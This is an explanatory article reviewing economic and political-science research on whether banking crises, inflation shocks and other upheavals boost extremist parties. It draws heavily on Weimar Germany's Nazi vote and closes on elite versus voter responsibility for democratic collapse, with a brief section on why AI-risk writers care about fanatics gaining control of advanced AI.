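# Do economic and security crises empower extremist political movements?

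## Crises, extremists and the ways power can shift

Economic and security crises are severe disruptions such as bank failures, wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics. Extremist political movements have gained a great deal from some of them. The Nazi party won under 3% of the German vote in 1928, the year before the Great Depression began, and more than 30% in both elections of 1932. After other crises, extremists gained nothing, or voters rallied behind the sitting government. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain why the outcomes differ, often by comparing elections before and after a shock. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question too, because they expect AI to cause upheavals of its own.

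"Crisis" and "extremist" can each mean several things, and a movement can come to power without gaining any voters.

### Kinds of crisis

A banking crisis is systemic when runs, defaults and failures spread across a country's banking sector. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) lists 103 such crises in 20 advanced economies since 1870. An isolated failure, like that of the London bank Barings in 1995, does not count.

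A recession is a more ordinary event, in which output per person falls for a while and then recovers. Recessions that come with a banking crisis tend to be deeper than those that don't, so it is hard to tell whether voters turned on the mainstream parties because banks failed or because people lost their jobs. Funke and colleagues address this by picking out recessions that involved no banking crisis but were deeper than the average banking-crisis recession. In these "non-financial macro disasters", output per person shrank by an average of 5.82% a year. If politics changes sharply after banking crises but not after these disasters, the depth of the slump cannot be the whole explanation.

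There is no good reason to expect voters who have lost their savings to behave like voters who fear another terrorist attack. Inflation hurts savers and people on fixed incomes, sometimes while the rest of the economy is growing. A terrorist attack is usually over within hours and may do little economic damage, but it gives people an enemy to fear. A war can go on for years and leave behind veterans, refugees and disputed borders. In an epidemic, the government itself restricts daily life and gets the credit or the blame. Rapid economic change, such as industrialization or the automation of factory work, has no obvious starting date and can make a country richer while ruining particular towns.

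### Extremists, populists, hardliners and fanatics

An extremist party, such as the Nazi party, is one that a study classifies as seeking to overturn the existing political order. Funke and colleagues call such parties "anti-system", but their category is broader than the label suggests. On the right, they include parties that dropped open fascism for a milder nationalism, and right-wing populists such as the UK Independence Party. On the left, they include Italy's Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party that many scholars would place on neither wing.

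A populist party sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. *The PopuList* (Rooduijn, Pirro and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for its database of European parties since 1989. The University of Oslo's definition stresses that populists distinguish the people from the elite on moral grounds, whereas socialists would do so on economic grounds. A party can be populist in this sense without wanting to abolish elections. Bulgaria's GERB, a central force in the country's politics since the late 2000s, is populist by this standard, though its positions are fairly moderate.

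Far-right parties are nativist and authoritarian. They believe the state should belong to the native group and should punish breaches of order severely. France's National Rally is also populist. According to a review of *The Far Right Today* in E-International Relations, the political scientist Cas Mudde divides the far right into an extreme right, which rejects political equality and majority rule, and a radical right, which accepts democracy but rejects minority rights and the rule of law. News of far-right gains may refer to either.

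Experts sometimes disagree about how to classify a party. In The PopuList, Rooduijn and colleagues list 112 European parties as far right and treat sixteen as borderline for at least part of the period. The PopuList's *Methodology* acknowledges that classification "inevitably involves interpretive judgment". The database also sorts parties into categories rather than scoring them by degree, so a party that drifts slowly to the right changes category all at once.

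Hardliners and fanatics are individuals, and they can belong to parties of any kind. A hardliner favors force or repression over compromise in a conflict. Ariel Sharon, for example, was a hardliner who led Likud, one of Israel's main parties, and won the 2001 election for prime minister during the second Palestinian uprising.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues, 2026) defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The most dangerous cases have all three, since a Nazi who lacked certainty could still change his mind, and one who was unwilling to use violence would not act on his hatred. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King's views were radical for the time, but he stayed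 open to evidence and opposed violence. Lenin does count as a fanatic, judging by phrases like "a desperate, bloody war of extermination", which he wrote in 1906, eleven years before taking power. Althaus and colleagues prefer "fanaticism" to "extremism" because "extremism" usually refers to movements on the edge of society, and they worry about fanatics who run the state.

### Four routes from crisis to power

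A crisis can lead people who backed mainstream parties to switch to extremist ones, or lead people who used to stay at home to turn out for them. But after an attack, support for the sitting government often jumps briefly, which political scientists call a rally effect. Anxious voters may also shift toward familiar, establishment candidates in a flight to safety.

Elites can bring extremists into government. In Italy's 1921 general election, the alliance that included Mussolini's fascists took 19.1% of the vote. The king asked Mussolini to form a government in October 1922, before Italy had held another general election.

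In a crisis, incumbents can gain emergency powers without extremists winning anything. A state of emergency is a legal condition that temporarily gives the executive powers it does not normally have. France's government declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament kept extending it for almost two years. If a government keeps such powers after the danger has passed, or uses them against its opponents, the result may be democratic erosion, a measurable decline in a democracy's elections, freedoms or checks on the executive.

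People already in power can also change their views. George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 against using American troops for "nation-building", but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, where they did a good deal of nation-building. It is hard to establish whether Bush's convictions changed or only his policy. This kind of shift is hard to measure in general, because nobody has systematic data on what leaders believe.

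Althaus and colleagues think that Hitler, Lenin, Stalin and Mao were probably all fanatics years before they took power. If so, this last route, in which power or crisis turns an ordinary politician into a fanatic, does not explain the most notorious fanatical rulers. Conversion may be more common at lower ranks. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some Nazi party members started with only moderate anti-Semitism and came to believe more extreme things because their careers and safety depended on professing them.

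Besides these four routes, a movement can take power by force. Althaus and colleagues believe that most fanatics who came to power did so through coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did.

Studying one way that power can shift reveals little about the others. The Nazi vote fell from about 37% in July 1932 to about 33% in November, yet less than three months later President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, encouraged by conservatives who thought they could control him. Conversely, the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party, rose from 2.9% of the vote in 2006 to 5.7% in 2010, but the other parties kept them out of government. It therefore matters whether a finding concerns more votes for extremists, more power for whoever already governs, or more extreme views among those in power.

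### Reading the evidence

The same change can sound large or small depending on whether it is given in percentage points or in relative terms. The Swedish rise from 2.9% to 5.7% is 2.8 percentage points, or 97% in relative terms. A party that climbs from 30% to 32.8% gains just as many points, but only 9% in relative terms. When Funke and colleagues report that far-right parties gain about 30% after a banking crisis, they mean a relative change, so a party on 10% would go to 13%, not 40%.

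It is harder to tell whether the crisis caused the change. Countries with weak democratic institutions may supervise their banks badly and also have more extremists, so crises and extremists would occur together even if neither caused the other. Extremists' success can also cause or worsen a crisis. Foreign lenders pulled money out of Germany after the Nazis' success in the election of September 1930, which made the slump worse.

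One partial remedy is to compare each country only with itself. Economists do this with "country fixed effects", which remove whatever is permanently different about a country, such as a long-standing contempt for parliament. Funke and colleagues found that, without fixed effects, the far-right vote between 1919 and 1938 was 4.6 percentage points higher in the five years after a banking crisis, a statistically significant gap. With fixed effects the estimate was almost the same, at 4.5 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could have been zero. Germany and Italy account for part of the interwar rise, and two countries are a weak basis for a general rule. Fixed effects also don't remove differences that change over time, such as a democracy weakening in the same years as its banks.

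Difference-in-differences is a stronger method, where the data allow it. The researcher takes the change over time in places that a shock hit and subtracts the change in similar places that it missed. Suppose the far-right vote rises from 8% to 15% in towns where a bank failed, and from 6% to 10% in comparable towns where none did. The calculation is

(15 − 8) − (10 − 6) = 3,

so the estimate is that a bank failure added 3 percentage points. The towns did not have to be equally right-wing to begin with, because the initial gap of 2 points drops out. They did have to be on the same path. If the towns with failed banks were already radicalizing faster, the researcher will wrongly blame the banks.

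Difference-in-differences also subtracts the 4 points that both groups of towns gained, even though the crisis may have caused some of that gain, since people in towns with sound banks read the news and fear for their own savings. If a national panic affected every town equally, the estimate would be zero. The method is therefore good at showing that harder-hit places reacted more, but poor at measuring how much a crisis affected a whole country.

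### The connection with AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect it soon have reason to care how politics responds to upheaval. Althaus and colleagues argue that instability makes fanatical ideologies more appealing, because people seek certainty when institutions fail, and that fanatical movements then add to the instability. Such movements can also grow quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party's founding, and Althaus and colleagues think AI could shorten the time between a movement's founding and its atrocities.

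They worry most that an extremist regime could become permanent. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Advanced AI might prevent both kinds of ending. A regime could use it to watch and censor its population far more thoroughly than any past dictatorship, radical life extension might let a dictator rule indefinitely, and new defensive technology might keep foreign armies out. This is speculative, but it explains why they care so much about who controls AI, meaning who decides how people build and use the most capable systems, and about the risk that fanatics might gain that control. A related concern is securitization, or successfully presenting an issue as a threat to survival in a way that justifies exceptional measures. Politicians and company leaders who describe AI development as a race against a dangerous rival may be doing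 this.

The case for singling out fanaticism rests largely on a count of atrocities. Althaus and colleagues collected 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, meaning it was at least among the handful of most important causes. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The two exceptions are the deaths in Leopold II's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War.

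This coding is their own judgment. They say they are not historians and call several of their choices debatable. The Second World War fills three of the ten places. Counting it once would leave eight entries, six of them fanatical, and two places to fill. Adjusting death tolls for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven. They also include the Ukrainian famine under Stalin because they consider it deliberate, but leave out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, because they consider it unintended. The exact figure of eight depends on such choices, but the broad claim that fanatics were involved in most of the killing looks fairly safe under any of these changes.

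*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) gives the broad claim some independent support. In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. But these are forms of group identity, and most people with a religion or an ethnicity are not fanatics.

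Even a perfect count of atrocities would measure only what fanatics do once they have power, not how often a crisis helps them get it. On that second question, the historical example Althaus and colleagues return to is Weimar Germany. But that is one country, and many other democracies went through the same depression without coming under a dictator like Hitler.

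## Elections after banking crises and inflation shocks

Funke and colleagues studied 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014, comparing the five years before a banking crisis with the five years after it. On average, the far right's vote share rose from about 6% to about 10%, while the far left's hardly changed.

These averages start in 1919 because Funke and colleagues found too few sources to classify parties before then, so they cover only about 60 of the 103 crises on the list. For the interwar years, the researchers mostly used the party labels from an earlier study of the Great Depression. For later years, they tracked the same parties and their successors, and classified each new party that won more than 0.1% of the vote by its platform.

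Some of the party labels are surprising. The far right includes the Swiss People's Party, a long-standing member of Swiss governments, and Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party. The far left includes the Green Party of England and Wales. Funke and colleagues found no far-right party with enough votes to include in Canada, Ireland or the United States, so a radical turn inside the Republican Party, for example, would not appear in their data.

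The far-left label for Italy's Five Star Movement, which won 25.5% of the vote in 2013 in its first general election, is probably the classification that matters most. Removing that label should make the contrast between left and right more convincing, because the far left would have done even worse without Five Star.

### Following the vote year by year

After adjusting for growth and inflation, Funke and colleagues found that the far-right vote share was 4.9 percentage points higher in the five years after a crisis than in all other years in the same country. For 1950 to 2014 alone, the difference was 3.8 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.5 to 6 points. The corresponding far-left estimates were −1.2 and 0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

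A five-year average hides the timing, and it doesn't separate a banking crisis from the recession that usually comes with it. Funke and colleagues therefore used local projections, a method in which the researcher runs a separate regression for each year after a shock. The clock starts in the year *t* when output peaks and a recession begins. For each later year *t + h*, the regression is roughly

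100 × [ln V(t + h) − ln V(t)] = country effect + F(h) + N(h) + controls,

where V is the far right's share of the vote at the most recent election. F(h) enters only if the recession came with a banking crisis, and N(h) only if it didn't. The controls are growth and inflation in the peak year and the year before. Because of the logarithms, F(h) is approximately the percentage by which the far-right vote has changed *h* years after the start of a banking-crisis recession.

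Part of the gradual climb in the results below comes from countries holding their next election at different times, not from voters slowly radicalizing. Norway's recession, for example, began in 1987, when the right-wing populist Progress Party still had the 3.7% it had won in 1985. Norwegians did not vote again until 1989, so the party's recorded share stays at 3.7% in year one and jumps to 13% in year two.

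Approximate percentage change in the far-right vote since the recession began, 1919–2014:

| Type of recession | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a banking crisis | 8 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Without a banking crisis | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Deep, without a banking crisis | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

The often-quoted rise of about 30% comes from the last figure in the top row. It is a relative measure, so a jump from a very low base can affect it greatly. In Sweden, for example, the right-wing populist vote grew more than sixfold after a banking crisis, but only from under 1% in 1988 to 6.8% in 1991.

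### Are banking crises really different?

The table suggests that recessions without a banking crisis do little for the far right, but the evidence that banking crises make a difference comes from the period since 1950. Between the wars, the far right's vote rose by 38% in the five years after recessions with a banking crisis, by 22% after those without one, and by 26% after deep recessions without one. The differences between these figures could easily be due to chance, and the interwar gains also depend heavily on Germany and Italy.

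Even in that period, the comparison with equally deep slumps is shaky. By year five, the far-right vote was up 36% after recessions with a banking crisis and 29% after deep slumps without one, but the 29% estimate has a standard error of 25 points. There were only about twenty such slumps, and one of them fits the theory poorly. Finland's economy shrank sharply after 2008, but Funke and colleagues list no banking crisis there at the time. The True Finns, a right-wing populist party, still rose from 4.1% of the vote in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011. Funke and colleagues mention this rise as one of the far-right gains after the global financial crisis, but in their regressions it counts as evidence that deep slumps can produce such gains without a banking crisis.

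*Ten years after Lehman*, a commentary from the think tank ECFR, observes that it is difficult to find a country that had a severe banking crisis in 2007–2009 and no surge in the populist vote. That may be true, but populists also surged in Finland, where the banks survived.

There is much stronger evidence for the comparison with ordinary recessions. After 1950, the far-right vote rose by about 9% in the five years after a recession without a banking crisis, compared with 36% after a banking crisis. The difference is almost certainly not due to chance, although the 9% rise itself could be.

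Just under 30 of the crises came after 1950, and 15 of those began in 2007 or 2008, so they provide far fewer than 30 independent tests. Reassuringly, the result holds when Funke and colleagues leave out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis, and when they adjust for turnout, the electoral system and whether the government is presidential or parliamentary.

The main winners from banking crises after 1950 were "New Right" populists such as the Dutch Party for Freedom. Traditional fascist and neo-Nazi parties also gained, but less. The typical beneficiary since the war has been a party that competes within the rules, which is a reason to doubt that the next banking crisis will bring a repeat of the Nazi takeover of 1933.

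### Weaker governments and fuller streets

Banking crises since 1950 have also weakened governing parties. These parties, which hold about half the vote on average, lost 4.4 percentage points in the five years after a crisis, and about one extra party entered parliament. Neither change occurred before the Second World War. In the years after a crisis, a government vote share 14.5 percentage points lower was associated with about one more major government crisis every three years.

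Protest also rose after banking crises, from about 1.2 large demonstrations, riots and general strikes a year in the average country to just under three. Riots increased mainly between the world wars, and general strikes increased only after 1950.

After deep slumps without a banking crisis, voters seem to have temporarily rallied behind the government. In relative terms, its vote share was about 9% higher in year three and 3% higher in year four, but the gain had disappeared by year five. The year-three estimate is imprecise, but the difference from banking crises is statistically significant in years three and four.

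### Why a bank crash might anger voters more

Funke and colleagues suggest that voters excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a war as bad luck, but blame a bank crash on bad policy, reckless lending and favoritism. If so, governments should lose support after bank crashes and keep it after other slumps, which is roughly what happened.

But bailouts would produce the same pattern, because rescuing banks with public money is very unpopular and governments rarely have to do it in other recessions. Bank crashes may also set debtors against creditors, or increase inequality more than other slumps do. Funke and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

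In *Financial Crises as Drivers of Populism*, Guiso, Morelli and colleagues point to credit instead. People usually get through a bad year by borrowing or drawing on savings. A financial crisis makes loans hard to get and reduces the value of savings, so it hurts middle-class people whom globalization had mostly spared.

Guiso and colleagues tested this using the fact that pay rises steeply with age in some occupations and hardly at all in others. People with steep earnings paths rely more on borrowing while they are young, so a credit crunch should hit them harder. In surveys from 28 European countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in economic insecurity raised populist voting by seven percentage points, almost doubling it. It also lowered turnout by more than eight points, so many disillusioned people stopped voting. These are effects of economic insecurity, though, which people can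 experience without a banking crisis.

All the cross-country studies also have the problem that bad government may cause both banking crises and extremism. Funke and colleagues say that their estimates may not be causal.

Pizzigolotto and Fraccaroli (2022), in *Credit Shocks and Populism*, compared German counties that lost different amounts of credit for reasons unrelated to local politics or the local economy. Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest private bank, lost heavily in 2008 on American mortgage securities, the failure of Lehman Brothers and the collapse of Iceland's banks. It then cut its lending at home. Counties where many firms banked with Commerzbank lost much more credit than counties where few did.

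Pizzigolotto and Fraccaroli compared how people's party preferences changed in counties more and less exposed to the lending cut. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the chance that someone preferred a populist party by 0.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 16% because few people in the survey preferred populists. Scaled up to the whole country, the lending cut would have added about one percentage point to populist support, or around 8% of what populist parties gained between the federal elections of 2009 and 2017.

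The German estimate is good evidence that a credit shock can cause populist voting, and also evidence that this shock explains little of the populist rise. It covers only one bank's lending cut, and that bank made about 9% of German banks' loans to non-financial customers. It also leaves out anything that affected all counties equally, such as anger at bailouts.

Pizzigolotto and Fraccaroli found little sign that the lending cut had damaged people's finances. But the local economy suffered in exposed counties and had still not caught up nine years later. Voters there turned most to parties that combined populist rhetoric with frequent talk about banks. Blame probably matters as well as hardship, since parties that used the same rhetoric but talked less about banks gained less.

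### How long the effect lasts

In Funke and colleagues' data, the far-right gain peaks about five years after the recession begins. It is indistinguishable from zero after year eight and down to about 20% or less by year ten. Governments' vote shares recover over roughly the same period, while the extra parties in parliament take about a decade to disappear.

However, the data end in 2014, so the crises of 2007 and 2008 contribute almost nothing to the estimates beyond year six, and the fading was observed after earlier crises. In a later article, *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch concluded that the recent populist surge had lasted longer and done more damage than those after earlier crises.

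Guiso and colleagues go further and call the crisis a tipping point. The average number of populist parties running in a European election rose from about 1.7 before 2008 to 2.4 afterward, and populism persisted after 2014 even though economic insecurity had dropped sharply. A new party could plausibly outlive the crisis that created it, because it has staff, candidates and a name that voters recognize. But the longer populists stay strong, the harder it is to attribute their strength to a crash years earlier, and by 2022 voters had a more recent grievance in rising prices.

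### When prices rise faster than anyone expected

In *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024) studied 365 elections in 18 advanced economies between 1948 and 2023. They used the same party labels as Funke and colleagues, extended to recent years, but combined the far left and far right, so their results don't show which side gained.

Federle and colleagues measured inflation surprises, meaning the actual inflation rate minus the rate that forecasters had predicted a year earlier. If the forecast was 2% and prices rose by 8%, the surprise is 6 points. Most of the forecasts since 1965 come from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the rest from statistical models. They added up the surprises between one election and the next, leaving out the election years, and compared the total with the change in the extremist and populist vote. They adjusted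 for actual inflation, growth, banking crises, and anything that affected all countries in the same year.

An inflation surprise of 10 percentage points raised the combined vote share of extremist and populist parties by 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%. That is a large surprise, equivalent to inflation exceeding forecasts by 2.5 points a year for four years. Unexpectedly strong growth lowered these parties' share, though the evidence for that is weaker.

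In the same regression, a banking crisis added about 1.6 points, less than half of the 3.8 points that Funke and colleagues found for the far right after 1950. The two figures are not directly comparable because Federle and colleagues include the far left, which gains little from banking crises. They also adjust for each year, which removes any effects that all countries shared in 2008.

Inflation surprises matter partly because firms are slow to adjust pay. In *Sticky Wage Norms and the Real Wage Cost of Unexpected Inflation*, Hurst, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied payroll records for a large sample of American workers during the recent inflation. Most firms gave most of their workers a standard percentage raise each year, and changed that percentage little when prices rose sharply. Real wages, meaning what pay can buy, therefore fell for many workers who stayed with their employer.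 In the countries Federle and colleagues studied, real wages had typically not caught up even eight years after a surprise.

Voters may be reacting to lost purchasing power. When real wages had grown more slowly than the country's own average, a 10-point inflation surprise raised the extremist and populist vote share by 2.8 points. When wages had grown at least as fast as usual, the effect was 1.3 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates don't establish that extremists gain only when pay falls behind. Each has a standard error of about one point, so the difference between them could be chance, and Federle and colleagues did not report a test of it.

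The protest data make the wage explanation more credible. Each extra point of surprise inflation was associated with about 8% more anti-government demonstrations where real wages lagged, but with no increase where wages kept up. This time, the difference between the two cases is statistically significant.

The main result is also less solid than the headline suggests. It is significant only at the looser 10% level when the calculation allows for shocks that countries voting in the same year may share. A separate database that scores parties by how populist their rhetoric is gives an estimate in the same direction, but one too imprecise to rule out zero. Federle and colleagues also found no clear effect on whether the opposition gained votes, although one would expect angry voters to punish the government first.

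### Pay and prices in American counties

The cross-country data are of little use for studying the United States, because the party labels that Federle and colleagues started from include no successful American extremist parties. Researchers using American county data have instead examined whether inflation helped the Republicans, then the main opposition party, return to power in 2024.

In *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, Riaño and Trebbi (2026) compared counties within the same state between 2021 and 2024, using local data on family budgets and incomes. Falling real wages predicted Republican gains but higher inflation did not, which fits the wage explanation well. Inflation was still somewhat associated with the presidential vote in a way that economic self-interest doesn't explain, perhaps because people resent high prices even when their pay keeps up. Federle and colleagues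 cite survey evidence that people credit raises to their own performance and blame higher prices on inflation.

Other county comparisons disagree about whether local inflation was linked to Trump's gains in 2024. The political scientist Patrick Flavin found that it was, according to PsyPost's *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse*. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found in *An inflation puzzle of the 2024 election* that the shift toward Republicans was largely uniform across the country, regardless of local inflation.

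Inflation could still have mattered even though the shift was uniform, because a comparison between counties cannot detect a shared reaction to national news about prices. Even if inflation did decide the election, replacing a government with its main rival is ordinary democratic politics and doesn't require any voter to become more extreme.

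## Germany and other democracies in the Great Depression

By 1932, more than half of German voters were voting for parties that wanted to abolish the Weimar Republic, a democracy little more than a decade old.

In May 1928, with the economy still strong, the Nazis won less than 3% of the vote. Then foreign lending largely stopped, industrial output fell by 40%, and unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. In March 1930 President Paul von Hindenburg made Heinrich Brüning, of the Catholic Center Party, chancellor. When the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, rejected Brüning's budget measures that July, Hindenburg dissolved it. The Nazis won 18.3% in the September election.

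A banking crisis hit Germany in the summer of 1931. Hindenburg replaced Brüning with the conservative Franz von Papen at the end of May 1932, and in July the Nazis became the largest party, with 37.3% of the vote. Their share fell to 33.1% in November. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and in March the Nazis won 43.9% in an election that was not free because of their violence and intimidation.

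The first jump in the Nazi vote, of more than 15 percentage points, came before the banks failed and only a few months after Brüning began cutting the budget, so the bank failures and the cuts can explain little of it. They could better explain why the vote then doubled.

### The failure of Danatbank

Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, had lent the equivalent of 80% of its capital to Nordwolle, a textile firm that had hidden its speculative losses in a Dutch shell company. Nordwolle went bankrupt in June 1931, and Danatbank failed in July. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from other banks. Dresdner Bank also failed, and the country's banks closed for three weeks.

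In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues compared 209 German cities. They counted a city as exposed to Danatbank if the bank had a branch there, or if the bank's client firms held an above-average share of local company assets. Just under half of the cities were exposed. Records of individual loans don't exist, so they identified each firm's banks from a handbook that named the banks paying out its dividends.

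Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. It rose by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in other cities in the same region, after adjusting for population, religion and the share of blue-collar workers. This difference doesn't seem to reflect an earlier trend, since exposure made no difference to the Nazi vote in any election from 1924 to 1930, and unemployment had not been rising faster in exposed cities before the bank failed.

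Incomes fell by about 14% on average, and by a further 7.8 percentage points in exposed cities. But Doerr and colleagues calculate that lost income accounts for at most a tenth of the effect on votes. That estimate may be too low, because they had income figures only for 1928 and 1934, which are a poor guide to how badly off a city was in July 1932.

Doerr and colleagues think antisemitism accounts for much of the rest. Danatbank's leading manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the crisis. In cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. The contrast was almost the same, 6.1 points against 1.8, between cities where a pogrom had ever taken place and those where none had. Only about 50 cities had a history of antisemitism by either measure,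 so the larger figures are rough. In cities without exposure to Danatbank, such a history did not reliably lead to bigger Nazi gains after the crisis.

Dresdner Bank's failure damaged local incomes about as much as Danatbank's did. Dresdner Bank also had many Jews in senior positions, but the press paid them far less attention than it paid Goldschmidt. Cities with a Dresdner branch had no significant extra swing to the Nazis. Economic damage seems to have won the Nazis more votes when they could blame someone well known.

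The overall effect is modest. If just under half of the cities swung an extra 2.9 points, that adds only about 1.3 points to the Nazi vote in the average city, out of a rise of 17.2. This estimate excludes any nationwide effect, even though Germans everywhere had to cope with closed banks and could read about Goldschmidt.

### Brüning's budget cuts

Brüning issued four austerity decrees between July 1930 and December 1931. They raised nearly all the main taxes, cut civil servants' pay and excluded many people from unemployment benefits. After adjusting for falling prices, central government spending fell by 14% between 1930 and 1932, and state spending by 8%. Brüning hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end Germany's First World War reparations.

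*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) followed 98 cities through the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933, comparing each city with itself over time. A one-standard-deviation cut in city spending was associated with a Nazi vote share about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Across 1,024 districts, tax increases had a smaller effect, just under 0.2 standard deviations.

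Cities may have cut their budgets because their economies were collapsing, and the collapse itself could have driven people to the Nazis. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. Some cities had relied more than others on money from the central government in 1929, so they lost more when it cut transfers across the board. When the researchers used only these differences, the estimated effect of austerity was about 15% larger. They also compared neighboring districts that had similar economies but were in different states with different budgets. The Nazis did better in the districts with more austerity.

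Cuts to health and welfare spending were most strongly linked to the Nazi vote. Death rates were higher where this spending fell more, and when Galofré-Vilà and colleagues adjusted for deaths, the link between spending and votes shrank by a third and was no longer statistically significant. They read this as a sign that austerity helped the Nazis by making people suffer, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

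Austerity can't explain the Danatbank result, because Doerr and colleagues compared cities within the same state or province, which faced the same state budget policy. Austerity and the bank's collapse probably both helped the Nazis. Hitler expected to benefit from the cuts: less than two weeks after the last decree, he published a pamphlet predicting that the decree "will help my party to victory".

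Papen began to ease austerity in the second half of 1932, and the Nazi vote fell that November. But the economy was starting to recover and reparations had just ended, so the timing is weak evidence that easing austerity reduced the Nazi vote. Scholars also disagree about whether Brüning had an alternative to austerity. The economic historian Knut Borchardt argued that Brüning had very little room for maneuver under the gold standard, and German governments could no longer borrow abroad.

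### Who voted for the Nazis

Unemployment and the Nazi vote rose together, but most of the unemployed did not vote for Hitler, according to *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008). The unemployed turned more to the Communists or, in Protestant areas, to the Social Democrats.

The ballot was secret, so King and colleagues had to use local totals to infer how each group voted. If a precinct had 247 domestic workers and 635 Nazi voters, anywhere from none to all of the domestic workers could have voted Nazi. They calculated these limits for 681 precincts and used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within them.

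The Nazis gained support in most social groups, but they did unusually well among people whom King and colleagues call the working poor, including shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic workers and people who helped in a family business. The slump had cut their incomes, but they were unlikely to lose their jobs. King and colleagues argue that unemployment benefits therefore meant little to them and that Communist plans to abolish private property put them off, while the Nazis promised to protect property and small businesses. This motive is plausible, but the voting data can't confirm it. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues' results fit this explanation quite well, since tax increases helped the Nazis most in rural districts and those with many self-employed people.

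Some of the model's estimates are hard to believe, such as that over 90% of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. The model estimates 24 independent unknowns in each precinct from 11 known totals, so the exact figures are less reliable than the broad pattern.

Religion also mattered a great deal. King and colleagues estimate that 44% of Protestants supported the Nazis, compared with 16% of Catholics. In many Catholic areas, domestic and farm workers stayed loyal to the Center Party, which had Church backing and links to local welfare programs.

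The Nazis took many of their votes from other parties of the right and center-right. Between 1924 and 1933, the nationalist DNVP lost 15 percentage points and the liberal parties lost 10, while the Social Democrats and the Catholic parties together lost only about 3. The Nazis also attracted nonvoters and supporters of minor parties. In Protestant areas, about half of the people in these two groups in 1930 voted Nazi in July 1932. Many Nazi voters abandoned the party that November, and most of them didn't vote at all.

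### From votes to office

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees without the Reichstag's prior approval. The Reichstag could cancel a decree by majority vote, but the president could respond by dissolving it, as Hindenburg did in July 1930. After the September election, the Social Democrats tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared the alternative would be worse. From then on, a chancellor could govern without a majority as long as he had Hindenburg's confidence, so the president's advisers became very powerful.

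Voters had also made it very difficult to return to normal parliamentary government. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half of the seats, so no coalition could have a majority without one of them. They kept a slim joint majority in November, even though the Nazis lost votes.

Hitler demanded the chancellorship after the July election, and Hindenburg refused. According to a review of Timothy Ryback's *Takeover* in The New York Review of Books, intense negotiations about bringing the Nazis into government took place in August 1932, November 1932 and January 1933. Papen had almost no support in the Reichstag, and his successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, lasted less than two months. Papen then helped persuade Hindenburg to accept a cabinet with Hitler as chancellor, Papen as vice-chancellor and conservatives in most of the other posts. Together,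 the Nazis and the DNVP, which joined the cabinet, had won little more than 40% of the vote in November.

Hitler then used Article 48 against his opponents. After a fire at the Reichstag building in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis fell short of a majority in the March election and needed the DNVP's 8% to get one. Later that month the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The Center Party voted for the act, and only the Social Democrats voted against it.

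### Did voters or elites end democracy?

Bermeo (2003), in *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times*, argues that political elites are usually more to blame than voters when democracies collapse. From twenty cases, she concludes that ordinary people's political preferences are surprisingly stable. Apparent public shifts to the extremes often come from new voters turning out or politicians changing sides. Elites then mistake the actions of a vocal minority for what most people want.

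Many interwar dictatorships began without extremists winning an election. In Estonia and Latvia, for example, the heads of elected governments seized dictatorial powers in 1934. The crisis in those countries gave more power to people who already governed.

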